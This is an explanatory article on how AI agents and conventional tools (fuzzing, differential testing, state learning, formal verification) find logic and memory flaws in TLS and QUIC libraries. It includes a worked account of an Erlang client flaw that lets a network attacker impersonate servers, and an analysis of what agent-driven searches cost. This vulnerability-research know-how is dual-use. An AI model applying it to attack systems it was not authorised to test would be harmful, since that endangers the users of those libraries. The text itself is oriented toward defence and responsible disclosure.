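# AI agents that find and exploit implementation flaws in TLS and QUIC libraries

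## TLS, QUIC and the ways an implementation can go wrong

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most traffic on the internet and lets a client, such as a web browser, check which server it has reached. QUIC is a newer protocol that has TLS built in and also handles the delivery of data, for which TLS relies on an older protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards, publishes both as numbered documents called RFCs. A small number of software libraries implement these protocols, and most browsers, servers and phones rely on at least one of them.

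TLS and QUIC libraries do not always do what the specifications require. AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as code search and compilers, now find some of these flaws and sometimes build working attacks from them. Maintainers can use the same findings to repair their libraries. Understanding most of these flaws requires knowing how a correct connection works.

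### How a TLS 1.3 connection begins

Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC 9846, 2026) is the current specification. In July 2026 it replaced both the earlier TLS 1.3 document and the one for TLS 1.2. Its goals for a connection are that the client knows who the server is, nobody else can read the data, and nobody can change the data unnoticed. All three should hold even against an attacker who controls the whole network.

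A connection opens with a handshake, which begins with key agreement. The client sends a message called ClientHello, which holds a random value, the versions and ciphers the client supports, and usually a "key share". In the classic Diffie-Hellman method, the client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ as its key share, where g is a public value in a mathematical group chosen so that nobody can feasibly work back from gᵃ to a. The server picks its own secret b and replies with gᵇ in its ServerHello. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ, because (gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ, but an eavesdropper who saw both shares cannot. The two sides derive keys from this shared secret and use them to encrypt every handshake message after the ServerHello.

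The client now has a private channel but does not yet know who is at the other end, because an attacker on the network can pick a secret number as easily as the real server can.

So the server sends a certificate. This is a file in which a certificate authority, an organisation the client already trusts, has signed a statement tying a name such as example.com to a public key. Certificates are not secret, though, and anyone who has visited a site can keep a copy of its certificate. The actual proof comes in the next message, CertificateVerify, where the server uses its private key to sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the handshake so far:

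Transcript-Hash(M₁, M₂, … Mₙ) = Hash(M₁ || M₂ || … || Mₙ)

The symbol || joins the messages into a single string. Because that string includes both key shares, the signature ties the server's identity to this key agreement, and an attacker cannot reuse it in another connection. The client must check the signature and end the handshake if the check fails.

Each side ends its part of the handshake with a Finished message, which contains a keyed checksum (an HMAC) over the transcript. Only someone with the handshake keys can compute it. A correct Finished message confirms that both ends hold the same keys and saw the same messages, so nobody has, for instance, removed the stronger ciphers from the client's list in transit. But when the server relies on a certificate, Finished does not establish who the server is, because an attacker who took part in the key agreement would also have the keys.

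If a client has kept a pre-shared key (PSK) from an earlier connection, the server can authenticate by proving that it knows the key instead of sending a certificate. TLS 1.3 servers always authenticate with either a certificate or a PSK.

After the handshake, the record layer cuts the data into records of at most 2¹⁴ (16,384) bytes and encrypts each with a cipher that also detects tampering. Every record needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. TLS makes the nonce by combining the record's sequence number with a fixed value derived along with the key. If a record fails to decrypt, the receiver must close the connection.

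TLS 1.2, which dates from 2008 and is still common, handles parts of the handshake differently. The server sends its certificate unencrypted. When it uses Diffie-Hellman, it sends its key share in a separate message called ServerKeyExchange, and it signs that share together with both sides' random values instead of the whole conversation. TLS 1.2 also has more ways to agree on keys. With "static RSA", the client encrypts a secret to the server's long-term public key, so anyone who steals the matching private key years later can decrypt recorded traffic. Protection against this is called forward secrecy. TLS 1.2 also has an anonymous mode, with no certificate and no signature. A library that supports this mode contains code that accepts an unsigned key share, and it must never run that code when the client has asked for an authenticated server.

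### What QUIC adds

QUIC runs over UDP, which sends individual packets without guaranteeing that they arrive or that they stay in order. TLS needs a reliable stream underneath it, so QUIC has to supply one. RFC 9000, from 2021, describes how it does so, and RFC 9001 describes how QUIC uses TLS. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs on top of QUIC.

QUIC's handshake uses the same TLS 1.3 messages but carries them in QUIC frames, with position numbers that let the receiver put them back in order. QUIC doesn't use the TLS record layer. Instead, it encrypts its own packets with keys that TLS supplies. The first packets use keys that anyone watching the connection can work out, later handshake packets use secret keys, and application data uses another set. Each stage has its own rules about what a packet may contain. QUIC also overrides TLS in places. For example, it forbids the TLS 1.3 message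 for changing keys mid-connection because it has a separate mechanism for that.

QUIC also has to handle things that TLS never did. One QUIC connection carries many independent streams of data, and each stream can be open, finished or cancelled, with limits on how much the other side may send. Connection identifiers let a phone move from Wi-Fi to a mobile network without reconnecting. Until a server has confirmed the client's address, it must not send more than three times the data it has received, because an attacker could otherwise forge a victim's address and have the server flood the victim with data. A QUIC library must track all of this at once, for peers that may be hostile, and it has many more states to get wrong than a TLS library does.

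### The libraries

The main libraries differ a good deal in where they run, and so in who is exposed when one of them has a flaw.

| Library | Protocol | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | TLS, more recently QUIC | Linux systems, web servers such as Apache and nginx |
| BoringSSL | TLS | Google's Chrome, Android and servers |
| NSS | TLS | Mozilla's Firefox |
| wolfSSL | TLS | Embedded devices, including cars and industrial equipment |
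| GnuTLS | TLS | Free-software programs on Linux |
| Botan | TLS | Applications written in C++ |
| MsQuic | QUIC | Windows and Microsoft's .NET platform |
| quic-go | QUIC | Programs in the Go language, such as the Caddy web server |
| ngtcp2 | QUIC | The download tool curl, among others |
| quiche | QUIC | Cloudflare's network |

Most QUIC libraries use a separate TLS library for the handshake, so an error in the TLS library can also affect users of the QUIC library. Several programming languages, including Go, Java and Erlang, come with their own TLS code. The worked example below uses Erlang's TLS client.

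### Requirements, and what it means to break one

RFCs mark their requirements with capitalized keywords. MUST and MUST NOT allow no exceptions. SHOULD means that an implementer may do otherwise for a good reason, having understood the consequences, and MAY means that the behavior is optional. Many of the MUSTs in Rescorla's TLS 1.3 specification are precise enough to test directly. For example, a peer that receives a handshake message out of order MUST abort the handshake with an "unexpected_message" alert, so a tester can send such a message and check for the alert. It is harder to judge whether ignoring a SHOULD is a flaw, since the developers may have had a good reason.

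The IETF does not certify implementations, and they depart from its specifications often enough to have affected the design of TLS. Many servers mishandled version numbers they did not recognise, so a TLS 1.3 client puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and lists the versions it supports in a separate extension.

Non-compliance is behaviour that breaks a requirement, and plenty of it is harmless. For example, every TLS record has a version field left over from older designs. Rescorla requires a TLS 1.3 server to write one fixed value there and the receiver to ignore the field. A server that put a different number on the unencrypted record carrying its ServerHello would break a MUST-level requirement, but a correct client would continue normally and an attacker would gain nothing.

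A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the security model forbids. Some vulnerabilities also violate the TLS RFC, but many do not. The RFC doesn't cover how a C program should manage its memory. It also leaves the details of certificate validation to RFC 5280, and the rules for verifying a server's identity to the protocols that run over TLS, so a library could follow every rule in the TLS RFC and still trust the wrong certificate.

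An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to reach an attacker's goal. A reproducer is a test that shows the flaw is real, for example by crashing the library on a developer's machine. Turning that crash into control of a server can take much more work, and sometimes nobody can do it. Reports about AI and security often don't distinguish between these stages, so a count of "bugs found" could refer to any of them.

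### Classes of flaw

Five classes cover most of what goes wrong in these libraries.

- In a memory-safety flaw, the program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes one in OpenSSL's code for DTLS, the version of TLS that runs over UDP.
- In a message-order flaw, the program accepts a message at a point where the protocol forbids it, or carries on without one that it needs. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54891* (2026), Erlang's TLS client kept unencrypted data that arrived during the handshake, and the application later treated that data as coming from the authenticated server. The same library made the right check when it acted as a server.
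- Certificate-checking flaws let the wrong certificate through. The TLS 1.3 client in a library for the OCaml language did not look at what a certificate was for, as OSV's *OSEC-2026-06* (2026) explains, so a certificate meant for a client could pass as a server's. Version 2.1.0 fixed this.
- Misuse of a cipher means applying a sound cipher with the wrong key, nonce or settings. GnuTLS fixed a case in 2020, CVE-2020-13777, in which servers protected their session tickets with the wrong key until the first time the key changed.
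- Resource exhaustion lets a cheap message use up a victim's memory or processor time. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation lists a flaw, since fixed, in which a crafted chain of certificates could fill a machine's memory and crash the Erlang system before the handshake had finished.

Some of these classes of flaw are easier to notice than others. A memory error often crashes the program or triggers a tool that detects illegal memory access. A machine that runs out of resources slows down or stops. But a client that skips a certificate check still makes an encrypted connection and exchanges data, and nothing in the logs looks odd. Flaws like this, where the code departs from the specification or the security model without illegally accessing memory, are called logic flaws.

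### A worked example: the Erlang/OTP client

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, comes with a set of libraries called the Open Telecom Platform (OTP). OTP includes a TLS implementation written largely in Erlang. In November 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw in the TLS client, CVE-2026-124286. The Hacker News article *Critical Erlang/OTP TLS Flaw Could Let Attackers Impersonate Servers* (2026) credits the security researcher Philip Calvin with discovering and reporting it. The article does not mention AI, so the case illustrates a logic flaw but should not count as evidence of what agents can find.

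The flaw in the Erlang client concerns TLS 1.2 with Diffie-Hellman key agreement. In the authenticated form of that handshake, the server must send a certificate and sign the key share in its ServerKeyExchange message, but the client enforced neither requirement. Intruder's *CVE-2026-124286* (2026), a copy of the public record, traces the error to two functions. When a server sent no certificate and an unsigned key share, one function classified the exchange as anonymous. The other, which was meant to verify signatures, accepted any anonymous exchange as valid.

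Each function is reasonable on its own. An anonymous exchange has no signature to verify. But the client never checked that it had agreed to an anonymous exchange, and it had not, because the two sides had settled on a cipher suite that calls for a certificate. The remaining safeguards all start from a certificate, so without one the client also skipped checking the chain of signatures back to a trusted authority, comparing the server's name with the one it wanted, and running any extra check the application had supplied. The client then reported that the connection had succeeded, even though the application had explicitly turned verification on.

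If a client accepts a handshake without the server's signature, an attacker can fully impersonate the server, because only the signature ties the key share to the real server. The client computes its shared secret with whoever supplied the key share, so an attacker who supplied it can derive the same keys and produce a correct Finished message. The connection is still encrypted, but the attacker can read and change everything sent over it. The attacker can also pose as any server, because no certificate limits the choice of name.

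An attacker must be on the network path between client and server to exploit the flaw. It affects Erlang programs only when they act as clients, and it does not affect TLS 1.3 connections. The maintainers fixed it in OTP 29.0.3, 28.5.0.9 and 27.3.4.14, and users who cannot update can restrict their clients to TLS 1.3. The affected versions go back to OTP 17.0, released in 2014. The error could last twelve years because honest servers send their certificates, so ordinary use never reaches the faulty path, and a test would reveal the problem only if it used a server that leaves the certificate out.

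The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-124286 in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Entries usually carry a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, and this one has 9.1, which counts as critical. CESNET's *Erlang/OTP fixes a critical vulnerability*, a notice from the Czech research network, gives the ratings behind the score. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by the user, but the attack depends on a special condition, which here is a position on the network path. The attack does high damage to secrecy and integrity but does not affect availability.

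A high CVSS score means that a flaw could do serious harm if exploited, but not that anyone has written an exploit. Intruder's copy of the record leaves the field for exploit maturity undefined. By contrast, The Hacker News reports that attackers used an earlier flaw in Erlang's code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, against targets in healthcare, agriculture and other sectors after its disclosure. That flaw scored 10.0.

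Calvin's discovery also followed similar ones in this library earlier in 2026. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-55953* (2026) recorded that the TLS 1.2 client did not check whether it had offered the cipher suite the server chose, so a server could choose an anonymous one. In September, the vulnerability database GCVE listed a flaw in the TLS 1.3 client, which skipped authentication if the server claimed to be using a pre-shared key that the client had never asked to use. The maintainers have fixed both. Within four months, three different missing checks had turned up in one library, and each led a client to trust a server without proof of its identity. TLS 1.3 has fewer modes to confuse than TLS 1.2, but it did not prevent this kind of mistake.

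### Flaws in code and weaknesses in mathematics

In all three cases, the client failed to require a signature. The cryptography, including the signature algorithms, was sound. Correcting one library was enough to solve the problem.

A weakness in the mathematics, such as a fast way to compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ or to forge signatures, would expose every library using the affected algorithm, including those with no errors. The remedy would be to move the internet to another algorithm, which takes years. Something similar has happened to hash functions. Researchers learned to produce different inputs with the same MD5 hash, and later did the same for SHA-1. Rescorla's document now requires endpoints to abort if validating a certificate would rely on an MD5 signature, and it bans SHA-1 from the CertificateVerify message.

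A protocol's design can also be weak, even when the algorithms are strong and the code follows the specification. In earlier versions of TLS, the format of ServerKeyExchange let an attacker obtain a server's signature on a message whose first 32 bytes the attacker had chosen. TLS 1.3 prevents this by putting 64 space characters in front of whatever the server signs. A library that followed the older specification perfectly still had the weakness, so comparing its code with the RFC would not have revealed it.

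## How conventional tools and AI agents search for protocol flaws

To find a flaw in a TLS or QUIC library, a tester must trigger the faulty behaviour and then recognise it as faulty. Ammann and colleagues, as summarised in *SpecMon* (2024), call these the two core challenges of testing protocol code in depth.

The flaw in Erlang's TLS client was hard to find because ordinary connections never reached the faulty code, and the client showed no sign of trouble when an unusual connection did. Most search methods would have missed it for one of these two reasons, which makes it a useful case for comparing them.

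### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. A modern fuzzer such as AFL starts from a few valid inputs, changes some bytes, runs the program and records which parts of the code ran. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Developers usually add a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer (ASan), which stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Without the checker, a program can read a few bytes past the end of a buffer and keep running with no visible failure.

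Fuzzing has worked very well for memory-safety flaws. By 2024, Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

Fuzzing was an early use of language models in finding flaws. A fuzzer needs a "fuzz target", a short program that passes the generated input to one part of a library, and writing good ones takes time. Google had a language model write them, and fuzzing with these targets uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, CVE-2024-9143, had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and it was fixed a month after Google reported it. In another project, the model's target exposed a flaw in a function that a human-written target already covered. A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a flaw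 that appears only with certain settings.

Cryptography makes fuzzing harder. If a fuzzer changes a random byte in an encrypted record, the receiver fails to decrypt it and closes the connection, so the fuzzer mostly tests the same rejection code. *SeriCrypt* (2026) compared two established fuzzers with one that changes individual fields while keeping the message cryptographically valid. Each ran for four hours on each of six protocols, including TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3, and the one that kept messages valid reached the most code on all six. *FuzzEval* (2024), a study of eleven fuzzers, starts from the similar problem that fields in a valid cryptographic input depend on one another and that general-purpose fuzzers struggle to find vulnerabilities in the libraries that process such inputs.

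Better inputs would still not have exposed the Erlang flaw to a fuzzer that only watched for crashes. The client didn't crash.

### Giving several libraries the same input

In differential testing, testers send the same input to several libraries and check whether the results differ. If eleven TLS clients reject a certificate and a twelfth accepts it, at least one of them is probably wrong, and testers can see this without first working out the right answer. Brubaker and colleagues used this method on TLS in 2014 with "frankencerts", certificates that were correctly formatted but contained false information. They found 208 discrepancies between popular TLS implementations, according to *ParsEval* (2024).

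*Identifying Logical Vulnerabilities in QUIC Implementations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used differential testing on 16 QUIC libraries. The team's tool, MerCuriuzz, sent the same traffic to two servers at a time and compared their replies. It also compared each server's use of processor time, memory and network handles with a normal baseline, because a server can send correct replies while it runs out of memory. The team tested 112 pairs for 24 hours each and generated ten million test cases. They replayed the suspicious cases three times to rule out flukes, removed duplicates and reviewed the rest by hand. They found 14 previously unknown logic flaws, 11 of which vendors confirmed.

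The manual reading was necessary because a disagreement does not show which library is wrong or whether the difference matters. The RFCs leave many choices to the implementer, so two libraries can differ and both be correct. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements into four groups: vulnerabilities, specification violations that would help only an attacker with unusual access, differences caused by an ambiguity in the specification, and differences that do not affect security, of which there are many. When a few libraries accept an input that all the others reject, the few are probably at fault, but an even split does not indicate which side is wrong.

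Differential testing also fails when every library makes the same mistake. The Erlang client, however, accepted a server that skipped its certificate, which a correct client refuses. A differential test that included such a server could have caught the flaw years earlier.

### Learning a library's state machine

Some flaws depend on the order of messages. A TLS server moves through states such as waiting for a ClientHello, waiting for the client's Finished message and being connected. In each state, it should accept only certain messages. State learning reconstructs this state machine without reading the code.

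The learner has a list of messages it can send. It tries short sequences, records the replies, and treats two sequences as leading to the same state if the library behaves identically after both. It then builds the smallest state machine that fits everything observed so far and checks the machine's predictions against the library's replies to new sequences. If a prediction fails, the learner revises the machine and tests again, stopping when it finds no more failures.

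Grouping sequences into states makes the method practical. Ten possible messages give a million sequences of length six, and each sequence needs a fresh connection. The learner never tries them all, so its final state machine is a well-tested guess that can miss a state the library enters only after a long, unusual sequence.

A message-order flaw appears on the finished diagram as a path that should not exist. In a TLS client, for example, it could be a path from the start to "connected" that skips the server's certificate. A learner acting as the server could in principle have found that path in Erlang's client.

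Ang, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations*, combined state learning with differential testing. They learned 186 state machines from 19 QUIC libraries in up to five security settings, including connections with client certificates and with pre-shared keys. The learner could also vary the time between messages because QUIC libraries act on timeouts. They compared the learned machines with one another because writing a correct model of QUIC by hand would have been slow and error-prone. They found 55 errors, and developers assigned five CVEs. They also traced one denial-of-service vulnerability to an ambiguity in the QUIC specification and proposed an amendment.

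Two states can also look the same from outside. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that observes the program's memory as well as its replies to find deeper states. The researchers used it on TLS and Wi-Fi software and found several departures from the standards and a serious vulnerability in a prominent Wi-Fi implementation.

### TLS-Attacker and QUIC-Attacker

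An ordinary TLS library is a poor tool for testing other libraries because it will not send malformed or badly timed messages. TLS-Attacker, an open-source framework from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, is built to send them. According to a research summary by Lantern, its two main building blocks are the "workflow trace", a script of the messages to send and expect, and the "modifiable variable", a field that the researcher can change before sending. The framework handles the rest of the protocol, including the encryption, so the altered message gets past the other side's first checks.

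In August 2026 the same research group presented QUIC-Attacker, which does this for QUIC. Erinola, Maehren, Brinkmann and Schwenk tested 15 open-source QUIC servers, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Researchers Uncover Critical Vulnerabilities in QUIC Implementations* (2026). They found eight vulnerabilities that let an attacker crash a server with unusual combinations of messages, and two more that let an attacker inject messages into someone else's connection while it was being set up.

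The more serious of the two injection flaws, with a severity score of 8.3, was in Alibaba's XQUIC library. It let an attacker insert application data during the handshake. The description matches OSV's *CVE-2026-6328* (2026), which gives the cause as improper checking of data frames in handshake packets and lists version 1.9.0 as fixed. The keys for QUIC's first packets are not secret, so correct encryption at that stage does not authenticate the sender. The specification therefore bans application data there, but XQUIC did not fully enforce the ban.

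The university's account does not attribute any of this work to AI, so the study is a useful baseline. A small team with a good tool found ten vulnerabilities in 15 servers in the same year that AI agents became known for finding such flaws. QUIC libraries are young and complicated, and evidently still had flaws that people could find without AI. A long list of QUIC flaws found by agents is less impressive if other methods would have found similar ones.

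The researcher's choice of tests limits what a framework can find. *SpecMon* discusses a TLS test suite that checks libraries for known attacks of one type. Such a suite is excellent for ensuring that old flaws do not return, but it is unlikely to find a similar attack that works differently. To write a test for the Erlang flaw, a researcher would first have had to consider that a client might accept a server with no certificate.

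### Formal verification and its limits

Formal verification aims to cover all of a library's behaviour, rather than the sample that testing covers. Someone writes a precise specification of what a piece of code should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, explains that such proofs can rule out memory-safety flaws and arithmetic errors. Bhargavan works at Cryspen, a company that develops partly verified cryptographic libraries.

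A proof protects only the code it covers. Bhargavan gives the example of HACL*, an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. It has about 135,000 lines of verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Over nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications they were proving the code against. More often, users found bugs in the supporting code, which makes up little more than 1% of the total.

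*Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), by the consultancy Symbolic Software, examines Cryspen's own libraries and lists five bugs in three projects. Some removed protections that TLS depends on, one let a malformed message crash the program, and another made a client refuse most valid signatures. In one project, researchers had verified cryptographic properties of the handshake, but their proof did not cover the decision whether to trust a certificate, which is the same part of TLS that failed in Erlang's client.

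*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), from the same consultancy, covers Cryspen's wider set of cryptographic libraries. Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities it reports were in unverified code. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant. If the specification contains an error, a proof confirms that the code has the same error. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the tool that translates Cryspen's code into the proof checker's language. Where the translation changes the meaning of the code, the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs.

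Symbolic Software sells security audits and was in a public quarrel with Cryspen over how to disclose the bugs, so its harsher judgements call for some caution. The two sides do agree that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that the rest needs careful review and testing. But Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified modules, and Kobeissi's four cases, if valid, contradict that.

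### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is a check that decides automatically whether a test run has revealed a flaw. ASan is a nearly perfect oracle for memory-safety flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that their team at the AI company Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and every one was real. If an AI model reports a memory error that doesn't exist, the program runs normally and ASan detects nothing, so the team can discard the report before a person reads it.

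A logic flaw has no such signal, because the program breaks no rule that a computer could check in every program. An observer had to know that this connection required a certificate, and that none had arrived, to see that Erlang's client had gone wrong. Differential testing gets some of this knowledge from other libraries, a framework gets it from the researcher's expectations, and a verifier gets it from a formal specification. *SpecMon* proposes another source, a monitor that follows a running program and raises an alarm when it departs from a model of the protocol.

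Sometimes even experts can't agree on whether the behaviour is wrong. Villa and colleagues describe a 2018 case, CVE-2018-0114, in a library that checks login tokens. The library accepted a verification key contained in the token, so attackers could sign tokens with their own keys. But the standard allows tokens to carry keys. The library's developers expected applications to decide which keys to trust, while the applications treated a successful check as proof that the key was trustworthy. No automatic check of the library alone could have settled who was at fault. The maintainers eventually changed the default.

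### The agent loop

An agent can read the code, the comments and the specification, infer what the program is supposed to do, and test whether it does. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published the fairly simple procedure they used with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers.

The search begins in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code and has no internet access. The model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. The team then starts many copies of the agent, each focused on a different file, beginning with the highest-ranked. Otherwise, many of the copies would find the same flaw.

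Each agent reads its file and forms a hypothesis, for example that a length check is missing on one path. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis. If the result is unclear, it can add debugging code or use a debugger and try again. It finishes by reporting either that no flaw exists or that it found a bug, with a way to reproduce it. Another agent then judges whether the reported flaw is real and important. This removes reports that are technically correct but describe minor problems in very rare situations. For the most severe flaws that remain, professional reviewers check the report before the team contacts the maintainers.

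This approach differs from asking a model for its opinion of the code because the agent runs the program. A model can misread a function, but a suspected memory error has to be confirmed by a run. Runs are less conclusive for logic flaws, where Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect means of validation. An agent can show that a client accepts a certain certificate, but whether the client should have accepted it is still a judgement. Their procedure used the same model to search for flaws and review the findings, so the reviewing agent may well repeat the searching agent's misunderstanding of the specification.

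### What an agent adds

The main advantage of an agent is that it can work from the purpose of the code, which a fuzzer cannot do. Carlini and colleagues found that their model recognised that a login function should admit only authorised users, and that it could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it did. This matters a great deal for TLS because the requirements in its RFCs are written in ordinary English. An agent can take a sentence containing MUST and look for the code that enforces it, as research systems such as RFCAudit do methodically.

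Sorint's *HAProxy HTTP/3 -> HTTP/1 Desync* (2026) describes how a researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find a flaw in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. The flaw, CVE-2026-33555, was in HAProxy's handling of HTTP/3 over QUIC, and the maintainers have since fixed it. The researcher asked precise questions about the code, and Claude Code traced the answers through successive function calls. Asking whether a certain validation step always ran exposed the flaw. Because a person supplied the suspicion, the case provides little evidence of what an agent would find alone. But asking the same question about Erlang's client leads directly to the missing signature check.

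Agents also find memory-safety flaws that fuzzers have missed. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, even though researchers had fuzzed the library heavily and written papers about how to do it.

Chai, a system by Villa and colleagues, uses an agent to choose the inputs for differential testing. The agent starts from a valid certificate and proposes a change, such as altering who may issue it. Ordinary software then builds and signs the altered certificate, so the agent doesn't have to get the encoding right. Thirteen libraries validate the same certificate. If their results differ, the software repeats the test and removes every change that isn't needed to cause the difference. The agent uses the result to choose its next change.

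Left alone, parallel agents would all try the best-known attacks first. Chai spreads them out with a rule called UCB1, which gives each line of attack a score. In its standard form, the score is

average yield so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of attempts overall and n is the number on this line. The second term grows when a line goes untried, so the system returns to neglected ideas even while another is doing well.

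With 1,500 certificates, Chai produced 147 distinct patterns of acceptance and rejection. MLCerts, the strongest earlier tool in the comparison, produced 73 from about 500,000 certificates and cost about ten times as much to run. But MLCerts found 43 patterns that Chai missed, so the agent did not make the older tool redundant. Chai's patterns led to the discovery of two serious flaws in how wolfSSL checked certificates, which the maintainers have patched. People can see that the libraries disagree without relying on the model, so they only have to decide what the disagreement means.

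### What it costs to find a flaw

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw, since patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs that together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

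To estimate what a find really costs, let c be the average cost of a run and p the chance that a run finds the flaw. The searcher always pays for the first run. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the searcher is back at the start. The expected total cost E is therefore

E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p.

For OpenBSD, c was at most $20,000 / 1,000 = $20. If one run in 1,000 found the flaw, p was about 0.001 and c/p was $20,000, the whole budget. That is the right figure for someone who wants only that flaw. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars.

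Spending the expected cost of a find does not guarantee one. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63%, so more than a third of such campaigns would miss the flaw. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 runs and up to $60,000. The formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success, which is a simplification because the agents looked at different files. Ranking the files first can raise p, and doubling p halves the expected cost of a find.

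A smaller experiment by Villa and colleagues shows how much p can vary within one library. They asked two coding agents to rediscover the two wolfSSL flaws by reading the source code. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found the easier flaw without a hint in at least seven of ten runs, at an average of $2.15 per run, or about $3 per find. It found the harder flaw in only one of ten runs, even when the prompt named the right file, at an average of $6.22 per run, or about $62 per find. With only one success, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.25% to 45%, so the cost per find could be between $14 and $2,500. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, found neither flaw in any run.

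Villa and colleagues put the cost of finding the same two flaws with Chai at $1.07 and $2.05. These figures were also calculated in hindsight. The whole certificate search cost $52.50, and someone then had to work out which of the 147 patterns mattered.

### The burden of review

For logic flaws, sorting real flaws from false reports can easily take longer than the search. Suppose an agent reports 200 candidate flaws, of which 10 are real, and an expert needs two hours to check each one. The review takes 400 hours, or 40 hours per real flaw. If 100 of the candidates were real, it would take four hours per real flaw. In general, the review time per real flaw is h/r, where h is the hours per candidate and r is the share of candidates that are real.

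A second agent that filters the reports helps, but less than its accuracy suggests. If it keeps 90% of the real flaws and rejects 90% of the false reports, it passes on 9 of the 10 real flaws and 19 of the 190 false reports. The expert then needs 56 hours to check 28 reports, or about six hours per real flaw. That is a large saving, but two thirds of the remaining reports are false and the agent has rejected one real flaw. If only 2 of the original 200 reports had been real, more than 90% of the filtered reports would be false. Almost none of the reports confirmed by an oracle such as ASan would be false.

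Confirmed flaws also have to be reported, which takes more work. Villa and colleagues needed two to five hours to prepare each disclosure, because they had to learn how the project worked and make sure they were not wasting the maintainers' time. At that rate, preparing disclosures for 100 confirmed flaws would take 200 to 500 hours, and that labor would cost many times as much as the computing that found the flaws.

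Anthropic hired professional reviewers to check the model's vulnerability reports. In 198 reports they checked, they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% and were within one level in 98%. Those figures measure how well the model rates severity, not how many of its original candidates were false. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might eventually have to relax the requirement for human review. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because the process took so long.

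## Experiments that check code against the RFC

An RFC states how an implementation must behave, which is much of what an oracle for logic flaws needs. But RFCs are written in English, and a test program needs something more exact. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used language models to turn RFC sentences into checks, which they ran on real protocol software. Some groups tested TLS or QUIC, while others tested routing, email or login protocols, and only the method of those others is relevant to TLS.

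### One requirement, from sentence to verdict

Rescorla's TLS 1.3 specification limits an unencrypted record to 2¹⁴ (16,384) bytes. An endpoint that receives a longer one must end the connection with a "record_overflow" alert. A typical system would handle this requirement in four steps.

1. The model reads the section on records and picks out the sentence as something an implementation must obey.
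2. It rewrites the sentence as a structured rule. The rule names the message and the field, what the sender may put there (a length of at most 16,384) and what the receiver must do otherwise (send the alert and close).
3. Software builds a test that breaks the rule on purpose, here a record of 16,385 bytes in an otherwise valid connection. A careful tester adds a record of exactly 16,384 bytes, which the library must accept.
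4. The system compares the library's response with the one in the rule and reports any difference.

A system that reads source code searches the code instead of running the test. It looks for the function that reads the record's length and checks whether that function, or one that calls it, enforces the RFC's limit.

Every step can go wrong. Another sentence in the specification allows encrypted records to be up to 256 bytes longer, so a model that applied the first limit to every record would report a flaw in every correct library. A badly built test can also miss a real flaw. If the test record is malformed in some other way too, the library rejects it for that reason, and the test doesn't reveal that the length check is missing.

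### Reading the code

*An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that later work calls RFCAudit. The system dates from June 2025 and ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An RFC doesn't specify which code in a program implements each part of it, so RFCAudit first uses an indexing agent to summarise every function in plain English and combine those summaries into descriptions of files and directories. A detection agent then takes one section of the RFC at a time, uses the summaries to find the relevant functions, and judges whether they comply. If it needs more context, it fetches the functions that call them, the functions they call, or the definitions of their data, and tries again. Before reporting a bug, it reviews its reasoning and drops the report if the reasoning doesn't hold.

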